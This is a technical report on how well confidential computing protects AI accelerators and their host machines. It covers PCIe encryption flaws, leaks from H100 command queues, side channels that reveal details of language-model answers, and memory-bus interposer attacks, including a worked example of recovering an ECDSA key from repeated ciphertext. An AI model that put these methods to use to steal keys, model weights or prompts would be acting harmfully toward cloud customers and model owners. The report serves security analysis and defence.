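AMD and Intel (2025) rate all three flaws as low severity on CVSS, a common scale from 0 to 10. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists higher scores in *CVE-2025-9612*, *CVE-2025-9613* and *CVE-2025-9614* (all 2025).

| Flaw | AMD and Intel, CVSS 4.0 | Intel, CVSS 3.1 | INCIBE, CVSS 3.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | 1.8, low | 3.0, low | 5.1, medium |
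| CVE-2025-9613 | 1.8, low | 3.0, low | 6.5, medium |
| CVE-2025-9614 | 1.8, low | 3.0, low | 6.5, medium |

Part of the gap comes from comparing two versions of the scale, so Intel's 3.0 is the fairer comparison with INCIBE's scores. For the reordering flaw, the rest comes from two assumptions about the attack. stack.watch's *PCIe IDE Spec Vulnerable to TLP Replay/Reorder* lists it as simple and requiring no special privileges, whereas Intel assumes it is complex and requires high privileges. Both assessments list only a small effect on confidentiality and integrity.

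Neither set of assumptions fits a cloud operator well. An operator already has high privileges, so the requirement for them lowers the score but doesn't protect the customer. Intel is probably right that the attack is complex, because the attacker has to hold back selected packets on a very fast link without breaking the connection. But an operator who keeps the machine for months has time to work on this. The bulletins from CERT/CC, AMD and Intel don't describe an attack on a working machine, so nobody has shown publicly how hard it is.

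PCI-SIG drafted a change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe specification. CERT/CC says manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems, and expects firmware and hardware updates. Customers cannot easily tell from their own software whether a machine has the fix, because IDE operates below the operating system and applications may not detect stale data.

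Intel published separate guidance for each flaw. As an extra precaution against the handover flaw, it recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, its technology for giving devices direct access to confidential VMs. So Intel's engineers found the problems before the main Intel feature they affected had reached production, which limited the damage, though the affected Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors were already on sale.

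### Which accelerators depend on IDE

CERT/CC listed AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. It listed the status of 19 other organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as unknown. NVIDIA gave no explanation, but the most likely one is that its accelerators were not using IDE in confidential mode at the time.

Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, which say that Hopper and Blackwell supported only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. Intel had already announced hardware support for TDX Connect in its Xeon 6 processors, but noted that customers could use it only once the PCIe devices and the host's software supported it too. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is designed to use TDISP and hardware encryption on PCIe. Graphcore's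 experimental IPU instead relied on the customer's software to encrypt everything in advance.

NVIDIA's "not affected" statement doesn't guarantee that a future system will be safe, because IDE needs two ports and one belongs to the CPU. An accelerator with a sound port could still send data to a host that accepts old packets.

### What a tap on PCIe used to reveal

Earlier attacks on unencrypted PCIe traffic show what an operator could gain by reading it. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu and colleagues recorded this traffic on three NVIDIA platforms and reconstructed entire neural networks that were as accurate as the originals.

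The bus carried the weights and the accelerator's commands in plaintext, but Zhu and colleagues still had to work out NVIDIA's undocumented command format, find the relevant packets, and put them back in order. They could then determine which operations the network performed and which numbers belonged to each layer.

Encrypting the payloads stops this attack, and knowing NVIDIA's command format no longer helps.

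*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) described an attack that needed much less information. It assumed that the attacker could observe only the addresses on the PCIe and memory buses. A network's layers use memory in characteristic patterns, so these addresses contain clues to its structure, though they do not contain the weights. Hu and colleagues pointed out that the method could work even when the data was encrypted. They published a later version in 2020 as DeepSniffer.

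An H100 hides most of those clues as well. Its accesses to its own memory stay inside the package, where an ordinary bus tap cannot capture them. Bulk transfers over PCIe mostly use addresses in the same small bounce buffer, so those addresses should reveal little about the model. IDE could make the PCIe addresses more informative, because a device using TDISP accesses the VM's private memory directly. Unless the system encrypts the address in the header, someone tapping the bus could see which areas of the VM's memory the accelerator uses and how often.

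### The study of a running H100

Gu and colleagues investigated whether the H100 protects everything that crosses PCIe, not just the large blocks of data. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s. Its software could assign only one accelerator to a confidential VM, so they tested one H100 and could not examine traffic between accelerators.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of some of its drivers but keeps the accelerator's firmware and much of its software closed. Gu and colleagues modified the open drivers to log what the drivers sent and received. For the closed software, they replaced a standard encryption library with their own version, which recorded every call. They also read NVIDIA's patents to work out what the hidden parts of the chip were likely to do. To see what the shared memory contained, they copied it from the host, which is the operator's side.

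They began with the accelerator's control registers, small storage locations that configure the chip and report its state. An operator can normally read many of these over PCIe. The team tried to read every 4-byte position in a 16 MB range, about 4.2 million in all. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, still returned a nonzero value.

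The firewall works on most of the range. NVIDIA has not documented the 1,042 remaining fields. They might contain only harmless information, such as temperatures, which an operator needs to run the machine, but outsiders cannot rule out that some reveal more. Gu and colleagues tested only which registers an operator could read, not which ones an operator could change.

They then identified six paths that data takes between the VM and the accelerator. The H100's 44 session keys protect different parts of these paths.

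| Path | What travels on it | Protection | What an operator can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Management commands and responses | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
| Small memory transfers | Driver data | Encrypted | Rough size, from timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Encrypted | When a new report arrives |
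| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and accelerator | Signed during set-up, then encrypted | The set-up queue and its completion signals |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed memory | Signed but not encrypted | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers and programs | Could not be fully checked | Unknown |

CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its accelerators, carries the data that customers care about most, but Gu and colleagues could inspect this path less than any other. They saw the closed-source CUDA software fetch keys for encrypted transfers, but had to infer how it used them. Asad and Grunseid provide some independent evidence. They counted thousands of decryption calls on a B200, which shows that bulk data passes through AES-GCM. The evidence is weaker for small items, such as the settings with which CUDA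 starts each program.

### What the command queues reveal

The driver manages the accelerator by placing commands in a queue in shared host memory. It encrypts each command but leaves the information around it in plaintext. Gu and colleagues matched their log of this traffic against the names of 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's developer software. They could read the commands because they had modified the driver in their own VM. An operator outside the VM would see only the encrypted commands and the plaintext around them.

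The shared area contains a table of 129 addresses, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. An operator can easily find the table by searching the host's memory one page at a time for a number that matches its own location. The other entries point to two queues, one for commands and one for responses, each with a header and 63 slots.

The queue headers show how far the driver and accelerator have got. Each message also has a sequence number and a count of the slots it occupies. According to Gu and colleagues, the count identifies the type of command with high accuracy if a message needs more than one slot. An operator could use this to follow the stages of a job, such as starting up, reserving memory and shutting down. These are management commands, so they would reveal little about what a user typed.

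Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 small memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of a VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it went into handling the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone watching the queue could therefore tell large transfers from small ones by their timing, but could not determine an exact size or any of the contents.

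The commands to erase memory are more exposed. The driver signs them but does not encrypt them, so an operator can read them when a program frees its memory. Newer NVIDIA drivers include a separate encryption key for this path but do not yet use it, which suggests that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt these commands later.

The operator can see all of this from the host's software. A tap on the PCIe bus should show the same plaintext when the accelerator fetches it, but an operator who can already read the shared memory gains little from one.

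### Moving a pointer

An operator can write to the shared memory as well as read it. The command queue is a ring of slots with two pointers, one marking where the driver will write next and the other where the reader will read next.

Suppose three slots contain encrypted commands to reserve a block of memory, fill it and release it. If an operator moved the read pointer back to the start after the accelerator had processed the first command, the accelerator would fetch "reserve" again. Moving the pointer forward would make the accelerator skip "fill", and moving it several times could change the order of the commands. Gu and colleagues argue that such changes, which require no decryption, could partly undermine the system's integrity even though encryption protects each command's contents.

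The researchers did not carry out this attack, and it might fail. If the command queue has the same replay protection as the H100's other channels, the accelerator would reject a repeated or skipped command, and the operator would only cause a crash. The queue does have sequence numbers, but they are in plaintext, and the checksum beside them seems designed to catch accidental errors, not deliberate changes. Whether the attack works depends on how strictly the accelerator's closed firmware ties each command to its place in the sequence.

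The set-up queue for unified memory has a similar weakness. An operator could redirect its pointers to a list of forged commands, but the accelerator checks a signature before running them and should reject them. An attacker would do better to replay old commands with valid signatures, but Gu and colleagues do not report testing whether the accelerator accepts them.

An operator could forge the signal on the erasure path that marks a block of memory as clean for the driver. The driver might then reuse the block before it has been erased. The harm appears limited when one customer has the whole accelerator, because the leftover data belongs to that customer. The reset between customers wipes the memory separately.

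Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too. Their tests used driver versions 550 and 570, so later versions may behave differently. The study supports NVIDIA's claim that the H100 encrypts bulk data, but casts doubt on the broader claim that an operator cannot learn or change anything important on the link.

### What sizes and timing reveal about a language model

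Even if every queue were perfectly encrypted, the operator could still see the amount and timing of the traffic. When a customer loads a model, the operator can add up the encrypted data that enters the accelerator. A total of 16 GB suggests about 8 billion weights at two bytes each. This could help identify a publicly available model, but it wouldn't help much in copying a secret one.

A running model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Asad and Grunseid list the return of the chosen tokens to the host as one of the encrypted transfers, so an operator could probably estimate an answer's length by counting these transfers. The estimate would be best on a machine that serves one request at a time. Commercial services usually process many requests together, which mixes their signals.

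Researchers have studied such leaks far more on networks than on PCIe. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer to the user. *NetEcho* (2025) estimates the lengths of individual tokens from packet sizes and uses them to help recover the text. If a service puts several tokens in one packet, an eavesdropper learns only their combined length. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends this approach to identifying which model is answering and which task a group of AI agents is working on.

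Speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, can make the leak worse. Easy passages arrive in larger bursts than difficult ones, so the pattern of bursts depends on the text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces results from an experiment in recognising prompts from a known list, where random guessing would have been right 2% of the time. The attack was right 99.6% of the time with one form of speculative decoding and 24% with another, even when the model's answers varied randomly. These results do not show that an attacker could read an unfamiliar prompt.

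These network results do not apply directly to PCIe. On the network, a longer word makes a larger packet. An accelerator normally returns each token as a number of fixed size, so "cat" and "constitutional" take the same amount of data on the bus if each is one token. The number of tokens and the pauses between them remain visible. The operator can also carry out the network attacks without PCIe, because the customer's encrypted network traffic passes through the operator's equipment.

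The closest experiment to the PCIe case involves a weaker attacker. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a victim's language model on one GPU and an attacker's program on another in the same server. The attacker could not see the victim's data or traffic. The attacker's program repeatedly read its own area of host memory and timed each read. These reads slowed down when the victim's GPU sent data to host memory.

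The duration of the slowdown had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the length of the model's answer. For models whose refusals are short, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. A customer with no special rights could carry out this attack.

The attack worked only when the victim's GPU sent data to host memory continuously, as it does when part of a model's work is moved to the host. A commercial-style service with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably, and the full attack failed on about a third of new victim processes. Song and colleagues did not test an H100 in confidential mode. That mode might weaken the signal, because the slowdown depends on how many different memory pages the victim uses, and a small bounce buffer reuses the same pages. An operator could avoid this problem by timing the transfers directly.

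Little has been published on what an operator could infer from a language model's encrypted PCIe traffic. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, notes that nobody had systematically studied several side channels of language models inside TEEs, including speculative decoding. The lack of a demonstrated attack on the link is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe from traffic analysis.

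The host's CPU is a better target for an operator who wants the exact words of a prompt. Before a prompt reaches the accelerator, software in the confidential VM converts it into tokens by looking up its pieces in a table. *OTRO* (2026) explains that an attacker who can see which parts of the table the software accesses can reconstruct the prompt exactly, even if the CPU and accelerator both have TEEs and encrypt all traffic between them.

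## Laboratory attacks that read the host's memory bus

An operator who records the encrypted traffic on PCIe needs the session keys to read it, and software in the confidential VM keeps those keys in the host's memory. That memory also holds the prompts and weights before the driver encrypts them for the link. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who compromises the VM also undermines the accelerator's protection.

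The CPU encrypts the VM's private memory with a key that stays inside the CPU. According to NVIDIA's slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, the key is held in a register. Nobody has recovered that key by tapping the memory bus, the wires between the CPU and its memory modules. The attacks described here exploit the addresses and repeated ciphertext that the encryption leaves visible.

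### Reading only the addresses

The CPU sends every address to the memory module in plaintext, because the module needs it to locate the data. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed how much an attacker can learn from the addresses alone. They put an interposer between the memory module and its socket in a machine with an Intel desktop processor. They recorded which addresses a program used while SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, protected it.

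Lee and colleagues attacked several targets, including Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice. Hunspell looks up each word of a document in a table built from a dictionary, and each word produces its own pattern of memory accesses. The dictionary is public, so they could work out the patterns beforehand and match their recording of the memory bus against them.

The main obstacle was the CPU's cache. If Hunspell has looked up a word recently, the entry is still in the cache, and nothing crosses the bus when the word comes up again. The simple attack recovered 44% of a random list of 10,000 words. Lee and colleagues then modified the operating system's SGX driver to confine the dictionary to a small part of the cache, so that entries dropped out sooner, and recovered 96%.

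*The Wizard of Oz* was harder because it repeats each word about 15 times on average. The attack recovered at most 21% of it, but 85% when other programs also competed for the cache. The spell checker ran up to 36% slower, which a user might not find suspicious.

These results come from a single run per setting, on a small machine with one memory module. A server spreads its data over many modules, so an attacker would need additional techniques to see most of the traffic. But the leak does not depend on SGX, because standard memory modules cannot decrypt addresses. The table lookups that turn a prompt into tokens produce a similar pattern of addresses, so the same method might recover prompts, though Lee and colleagues tested neither a language model nor a confidential VM.

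Later papers often describe this attack as needing equipment worth $170,000. That was the purchase price of the most expensive of three analysers that Lee and colleagues surveyed. Suppliers rented out the other two for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. The team used an analyser belonging to the memory maker SK Hynix.

### From addresses to ciphertext

Lee and colleagues would have gained little by also recording the encrypted data, because the SGX version they attacked varied its encryption with every write. That version could protect only 93.5 MB of memory on the processors then available. Server processors now protect up to a terabyte, but they use deterministic encryption.

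*WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) exploited this change on Intel servers with DDR4 memory, using a passive interposer that copied the signals without altering them. The attack costs less than $1,000 with second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

The researchers could use old equipment because they slowed the memory down. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* gives the reduced speed as 1,333 million transfers per second, less than half of what such servers can normally reach. A cloud operator can also slow the memory down, because it configures the machine.

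WireTap extracted the private key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. The researchers worked out the key by recognising repeated ciphertexts, without breaking AES or finding the memory encryption key.

### A key from 64 ciphertexts

The signatures in question use ECDSA, a common signature scheme. The signer has a permanent private key *d*. For each signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* and derives a public number *r* from it. If *e* is a hash of the message and *n* is a public constant, the other half of the signature is

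s = k⁻¹(e + d·r) mod n

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* under this rule. Anyone who sees the signature knows *r* and *s*, and in an attestation report also *e*. He, in *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, gives the rearrangement that an attacker needs:

d = r⁻¹(k·s − e) mod n

For example, if n = 23, d = 7, k = 10, r = 5 and e = 3, then k⁻¹ is 7, because 10 × 7 = 70, which leaves 1 after division by 23. (In a real signature, *r* would follow from *k*.) The signer computes 7 × (3 + 7 × 5) = 266, which leaves s = 13. An attacker who knows that *k* was 10 computes 10 × 13 − 3 = 127, which leaves 12. Since r⁻¹ is 14, the attacker then computes 14 × 12 = 168, which leaves 7, the private key *d*.

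So a single leaked *k* lets the attacker compute *d* and sign anything. A real *k* has 256 bits, too many to guess, but the software that computes *r* doesn't handle them all at once.

Suppose the routine reads *k* four bits at a time. Four bits have 16 possible values, so the routine first prepares a table with one entry for each value. It then goes through *k* in 64 steps. At each step it looks up the entry for the next four bits and copies that entry to a working location in memory. Over the whole signature, this location holds 64 values in turn, all from the same table of 16.

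Memory encryption hides the entries, but the same entry at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The attacker first builds a dictionary by having their own program write the 16 known entries to that address while the interposer records each ciphertext. For example, entry 9 might produce a ciphertext beginning 5C and entry 2 one beginning E1. If the bus then shows 5C, E1, 5C while the victim signs, the corresponding 12 bits of *k* encode 9, 2, 9. After 64 matches, the attacker has all of *k* and can solve for *d*.

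Intel's actual code works on slightly larger pieces, reportedly five bits at a time with signed digits from −16 to 16, so the dictionary has 33 entries. Building it in a separate program works because all SGX programs on one machine share a memory encryption key.

Confidential VMs have separate keys, so an attacker can't build a dictionary for one VM inside another. This makes the toy attack harder but does not stop it. The 64 ciphertexts still fall into at most 16 groups, and there are only 16! ways to assign the 16 entries to the groups:

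16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³

The attacker can test each assignment by checking whether the resulting *k* gives the public *r*. Twenty trillion tests are feasible on a large set of computers. Guessing *k* directly would mean searching about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

### Why constant-time code does not help

The timing of a computation and the addresses it uses can reveal a key. The standard defence is constant-time code, which carries out the same steps at the same addresses whatever the secret is. In the toy case, a constant-time routine would read all 16 table entries at every step and keep only the one it needs. An attacker who records addresses, as Lee and colleagues did, would then see the same sequence for every *k*.

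Constant-time code writes the entry that the routine keeps to the same address every time. An attacker with a ciphertext dictionary needs this, because ciphertexts are comparable only if they come from the same address. *Obelix* (2025), a proposal for hiding side channels, calls constant-time implementations "particularly vulnerable" to this attack.

A cryptographic library can therefore leak keys even when it follows the accepted rules for protecting them. Those rules work only if an observer can't compare encrypted values, and deterministic encryption makes that comparison possible.

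### TEE.fail

WireTap worked on DDR4 memory. It could not attack Intel's confidential VMs because machines with TDX use DDR5, and Keysight wrote at the time that the weakness did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. In October 2025, most of the same researchers and one new colleague showed that it did, with an attack called TEE.fail. In the poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe it as the first attack to read ciphertext from a server's DDR5 bus.

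The researchers attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC Zen 5 processors, again for less than $1,000. Intel lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected too. The interposer sat between a memory module and its slot and fed an outdated second-hand analyser that was not designed for DDR5. He says the researchers slowed the bus for this attack as well. His figure of 1,333 million transfers per second probably describes the WireTap attack, since it is far below standard DDR5 speeds.

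The equipment could watch only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight modules for SGX or TDX, which makes 16 channels with DDR5, so most of the victim's data would normally travel on channels the equipment couldn't watch. Chuang and colleagues got around this by controlling the operating system. They worked out which addresses belonged to which channel and changed the kernel so that the data they wanted used the watched channel. They also forced data out of the CPU's caches and paused the victim at chosen moments, in sync with the analyser.

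An operator controls the host's operating system and can decide where a protected program's memory is physically located, even without being able to read it. This would be very difficult for a thief who had only attached a device to the memory.

Intel's SGX and TDX both rely on a small Intel-signed program that holds the machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key by observing a single signature on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", meaning it was not missing any security updates. With the key, they could certify their own signing keys and produce valid reports for software running outside any TEE.

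Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from an SGX program. They found that TDX also encrypts memory deterministically, but their Intel results do not include a key taken from inside a running TDX confidential VM.

On AMD processors, the victim was a confidential VM. Earlier versions of SEV-SNP let the host's software read a VM's ciphertext, and Wilke's University of Lübeck dissertation describes how an attacker could learn about the plaintext by watching the ciphertext for changes. AMD responded with Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading the ciphertext but does not stop an interposer. Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys on a processor that supports Ciphertext Hiding. The keys came from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its ECDSA code is constant-time.

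Those keys belonged to software inside the VM and were not AMD's attestation keys, so this result alone would not let an attacker forge an AMD report. *TEE Anchor* gives SGX and TDX as examples of TEEs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

The researchers also took a key for an elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman exchange from an application on an Intel machine, without using the stolen attestation key. The application belonged to Secret, a blockchain network that relies on SGX for privacy. Removing every attestation key from memory would therefore not solve the problem.

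### Could an operator get the accelerator's session keys?

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from an Intel CPU and attacked no NVIDIA component. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged CPU report with a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer, and never read an accelerator's memory, firmware or keys. One account lists "NVIDIA TEE" among the affected platforms, which wrongly suggests a flaw in the accelerator. SecurityWeek is more accurate when it says that an attacker can use the extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing.

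Nobody appears to have published an experiment that extracts an accelerator's session keys from a confidential VM by tapping the memory bus. The feasibility of such an attack is only inferred, and some targets are better than others.

A session key in memory is a poor target for a dictionary attack. Its 256 random bits fill two 16-byte blocks, and a dictionary for one block would need 2¹²⁸ entries. Intel describes WireTap as a way to read "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. Most model weights would also be safe from a dictionary, because at two bytes per weight a block holds eight of them, and the number of combinations is far too large.

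The exchange that creates the session keys looks more vulnerable. The driver and the accelerator use Diffie-Hellman, and if the driver uses the elliptic-curve version, it processes a secret number much as the signing routine does. An operator who recovered this number could compute the shared secret, derive the session keys, and decrypt PCIe traffic recorded earlier in the session, including the weights as they entered the accelerator. The driver uses the number only once, but the TEE.fail attack also worked from a single signature.

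Two of the results support this route. The key taken from the Secret application shows that Diffie-Hellman software can leak through the bus, and the OpenSSL keys show that extraction works inside a confidential VM on AMD. An operator would still have to find the driver's working memory inside the VM, make the right data cross the watched channel, and handle any shortcuts in the driver's cryptographic code. These are serious engineering problems, but they resemble ones Chuang and colleagues solved, so relying on them for protection would be unwise.

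An operator who wanted the weights might not need the session keys. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the VM holds a private key that decrypts the model's key, and it must compute with this private key in host memory. An operator who extracted the private key could decrypt the model's key and then the model files, which already pass through the operator's network and storage in encrypted form. Nobody has demonstrated this either, and whether it would work depends on the customer's decryption software.

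### The makers' replies and the question of cost

Intel and AMD responded on 28 October 2025 by restating that they consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel had already declined to assign WireTap a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD confirmed that the researchers had compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data on a running machine, and said it did not plan to provide mitigations.

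Neither company disputed the results. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update (a patch to a processor's internal instructions) could change how the memory encryption works. Machines already in service will therefore remain exposed until their owners replace them. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

The researchers respond that the exclusions don't match the way people use these processors. The makers designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator, but many customers use a TEE because they do not want to trust the operator. In some blockchain networks, anyone can join with a machine at home as long as its attestation report is valid. Defenders of such systems had argued that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory, but a hobbyist's setup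 for less than $1,000 refutes the claim about expense.

He replies that the practical effect on large cloud companies is small, because they control access to their buildings, divide responsibilities among staff and audit activity. These controls don't protect a customer whose adversary is the cloud company.

The fall in the price of tapping a memory bus matters less to a cloud operator than the headlines suggest. Lee and colleagues found analysers for rent at $6,500 a month in 2019, which a company that buys servers full of accelerators could always have afforded. Keysight, by contrast, writes that excluding physical attacks made sense when tapping a bus took million-dollar equipment. The more important change for the operator is that server memory now reveals when values repeat, and researchers have shown how to use those repetitions to recover keys.

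The cheap equipment is much less useful to a technician who has only five minutes at the rack. The machine needs slowed memory and a modified operating system, the analyser has to stay connected while the customer's software runs, and someone has to match the recordings afterwards.

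## Laboratory attacks that alter the host's memory

An operator with a device on the memory bus can change what the CPU reads back, whereas TEE.fail and the other attacks that record the bus leave the data unchanged. Substituting an old ciphertext is far more useful to the operator than making random changes, because the old ciphertext still decrypts to meaningful data. Random changes decrypt to noise and probably crash the confidential VM.

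### Why server memory lost its freshness

The first version of SGX detected when an attacker put old data back into protected memory. It kept a counter for each piece of that memory, raised the counter with every write, and included it in the check value. The old data's check value therefore no longer matched the counter.

The counters didn't all fit on the chip, so SGX kept most of them in main memory, where an attacker could restore old counters too. SGX therefore protected each group of counters with another counter, and so on up a tree, until the top level was small enough to stay inside the CPU. An attacker could replay everything except that top level, but the CPU would detect that the old data didn't match it.

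According to *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020), SGX set aside 128 MB of protected memory and used almost 32 MB of it for security metadata, including the tree. The rest was enough for a password manager but much too small for a database.

Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain why Intel dropped the tree from its server processors. Intel first published their paper in March 2021. They saw two ways to protect more memory. Intel could store more top-level counters on the chip, but the protected memory would grow only in proportion. It could also add levels to the tree, each of which would multiply the protected memory by eight. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) gives the size of protected memory in the server version as 512 GB, which would have taken four more levels:

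128 MB × 8⁴ = 512 GB

Each level of the tree can require another memory read before the CPU can verify the data it requested. If the tree had still taken up a quarter of the memory, it would also have used 128 GB of the 512 GB. Without the tree, the only remaining overhead is a small delay for encryption.

Intel still cites this paper when it says that interposer attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption. AMD's SEV encryption never protected against replay, so AMD had no integrity tree to remove.

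The tree had also detected aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cell, letting an attacker reach protected data through an unprotected address. Johnson and colleagues describe two substitutes for the tree. Intel uses one of the spare error-correction bits in server memory to mark data written by protected software. Ordinary software that reads marked data gets a fixed value instead, and SGX shuts down if protected software reads unmarked data.

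The mark does not help when both addresses belong to protected software. Johnson and colleagues write that no hardware could detect such an alias on a running machine. Trusted firmware checks for aliases once, when the machine starts.

### What an old ciphertext is good for

An attacker who can restore old ciphertext can undo a change, such as a withdrawn permission. The attacker can also exploit the reassignment of memory from one program to another. The system normally wipes the memory first, but the attacker can undo the wipe by restoring the old ciphertext. If both programs use the same encryption key, the second can then read the first's data.

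A page's purpose can also change, so numbers that a program stored as ordinary data might later be in a page that the CPU reads to control memory access. An attacker who controls the program can choose those numbers freely. The CPU encrypts them, so the attacker doesn't need to know the key.

### BadRAM: a false memory size

Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size and settings. The machine reads this chip at start-up to determine how much memory is installed. The BadRAM attack, which researchers disclosed in December 2024, changes the stored size.

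For example, a 16 GB module might report 32 GB. The CPU then uses addresses up to 32 GB, but the module has no cells for the upper half and ignores the extra address bit, so address 20 GB leads to the same cell as address 4 GB. *When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack, calls the upper half "ghost" memory and says the method applies to DDR4 and DDR5 modules.

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of which VM owns each page of memory, and the CPU blocks the host from writing to a VM's pages. BadRAM bypassed this defence with a ghost address, which is a second address for memory the VM already uses. The table lists the ghost address as free for the host to use, so the CPU allows the access and the memory module changes the VM's data. The host sees only ciphertext, but it can save the ciphertext and restore it later.

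In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to the module. They could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any SEV-protected VM. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* attributes the flaw's medium severity rating to the high barrier for attackers.

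Intel's server processors already had the start-up check for aliases and the mark in the spare bits, which protected them against BadRAM. On the older SGX, the attack revealed only which memory locations a program was writing to. AMD responded by adding a start-up alias check to SEV-SNP.

### Battering RAM: an alias that appears later

In 2025 De Meulemeester and three colleagues at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for DDR4 memory that cost less than $50. It passes every signal through unchanged while the machine starts, so a start-up check for aliases cannot detect one. Later, a switch creates the alias by holding some of the address wires at zero.

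For example, the four-bit addresses 0110 and 0010 differ only in the second bit from the left. If the interposer holds the wire carrying that bit at zero, both addresses lead to 0010. The module still reports its true size, and the CPU gets no sign of the change.

On Intel machines, the attack exploited the memory encryption key that all SGX programs share. According to Keysight, the researchers captured ciphertext from a victim program and replayed it into a new SGX program they controlled. The CPU decrypted it, so the new program could read the victim's data. The researchers could also write data of their choice into a victim program.

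AMD gives each VM its own key, so the researchers attacked the attestation process instead. When a VM starts, AMD's security processor computes a hash of the VM's software for later attestation reports. The researchers saved the encrypted hash of a legitimate VM and restored it while a VM with a backdoor was starting. The security processor then attested the backdoored VM as if it were the legitimate one.

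According to The Hacker News, Intel, AMD and Arm replied that physical attacks were out of scope. AMD said in its bulletin on memory aliasing that it planned no mitigations. The researchers argued that a real defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

Intel pointed to a partial remedy, the optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that this mode stores a check value for every 64 bytes of memory. If an attacker uses an alias to put data encrypted under one key where the CPU expects data encrypted under another, the check fails. But an old copy of the data still passes if it was encrypted with the same key for the same address.

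Battering RAM matters less for accelerators than its low price suggests. It works only on DDR4, while every machine with TDX uses DDR5.

### DDRop: a write that never arrives

DDR5 sends commands and addresses in a different format, which makes the address trick impractical. For *DDRop*, published in September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues instead built an interposer that discards selected writes, so the memory keeps its old contents.

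The attack exploits the memory's error handling. A memory module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it ignores the command and alerts the CPU. The interposer deliberately causes such an error in a write command and blocks the alert, so the CPU carries on as if the write had succeeded.

This attack gets past both earlier defences. A start-up check for aliases finds nothing because the attack never creates one, and the integrity mode accepts the old data because its check value matches.

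The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, so it avoids the slowed bus that made TEE.fail easier to notice. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

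Intel had some warning. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues wrote that the old counter tree stopped, among other attacks, changes to memory settings that prevent writes from taking effect, though they had software attacks in mind. By October 2025, the security company Fortanix had also told Intel about a potential attack that would need an interposer capable of replay.

### From one lost write to any address

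On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used lost writes to gain access to the whole machine's memory. They did this through the page tables, which translate the addresses a VM uses into physical addresses in the memory modules. Anyone who can edit a VM's page tables can choose which physical memory the VM accesses.

TDX therefore keeps these tables away from the host by encrypting them under the VM's own key and letting only the TDX module, a piece of trusted firmware, change them. The attacker needs their own confidential VM on the same machine, which an operator can start.

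1. The attacker prepares a page of memory whose ciphertext, under the attacking VM's key, decrypts to numbers in the format of page-table entries. As ordinary data, these numbers are harmless.
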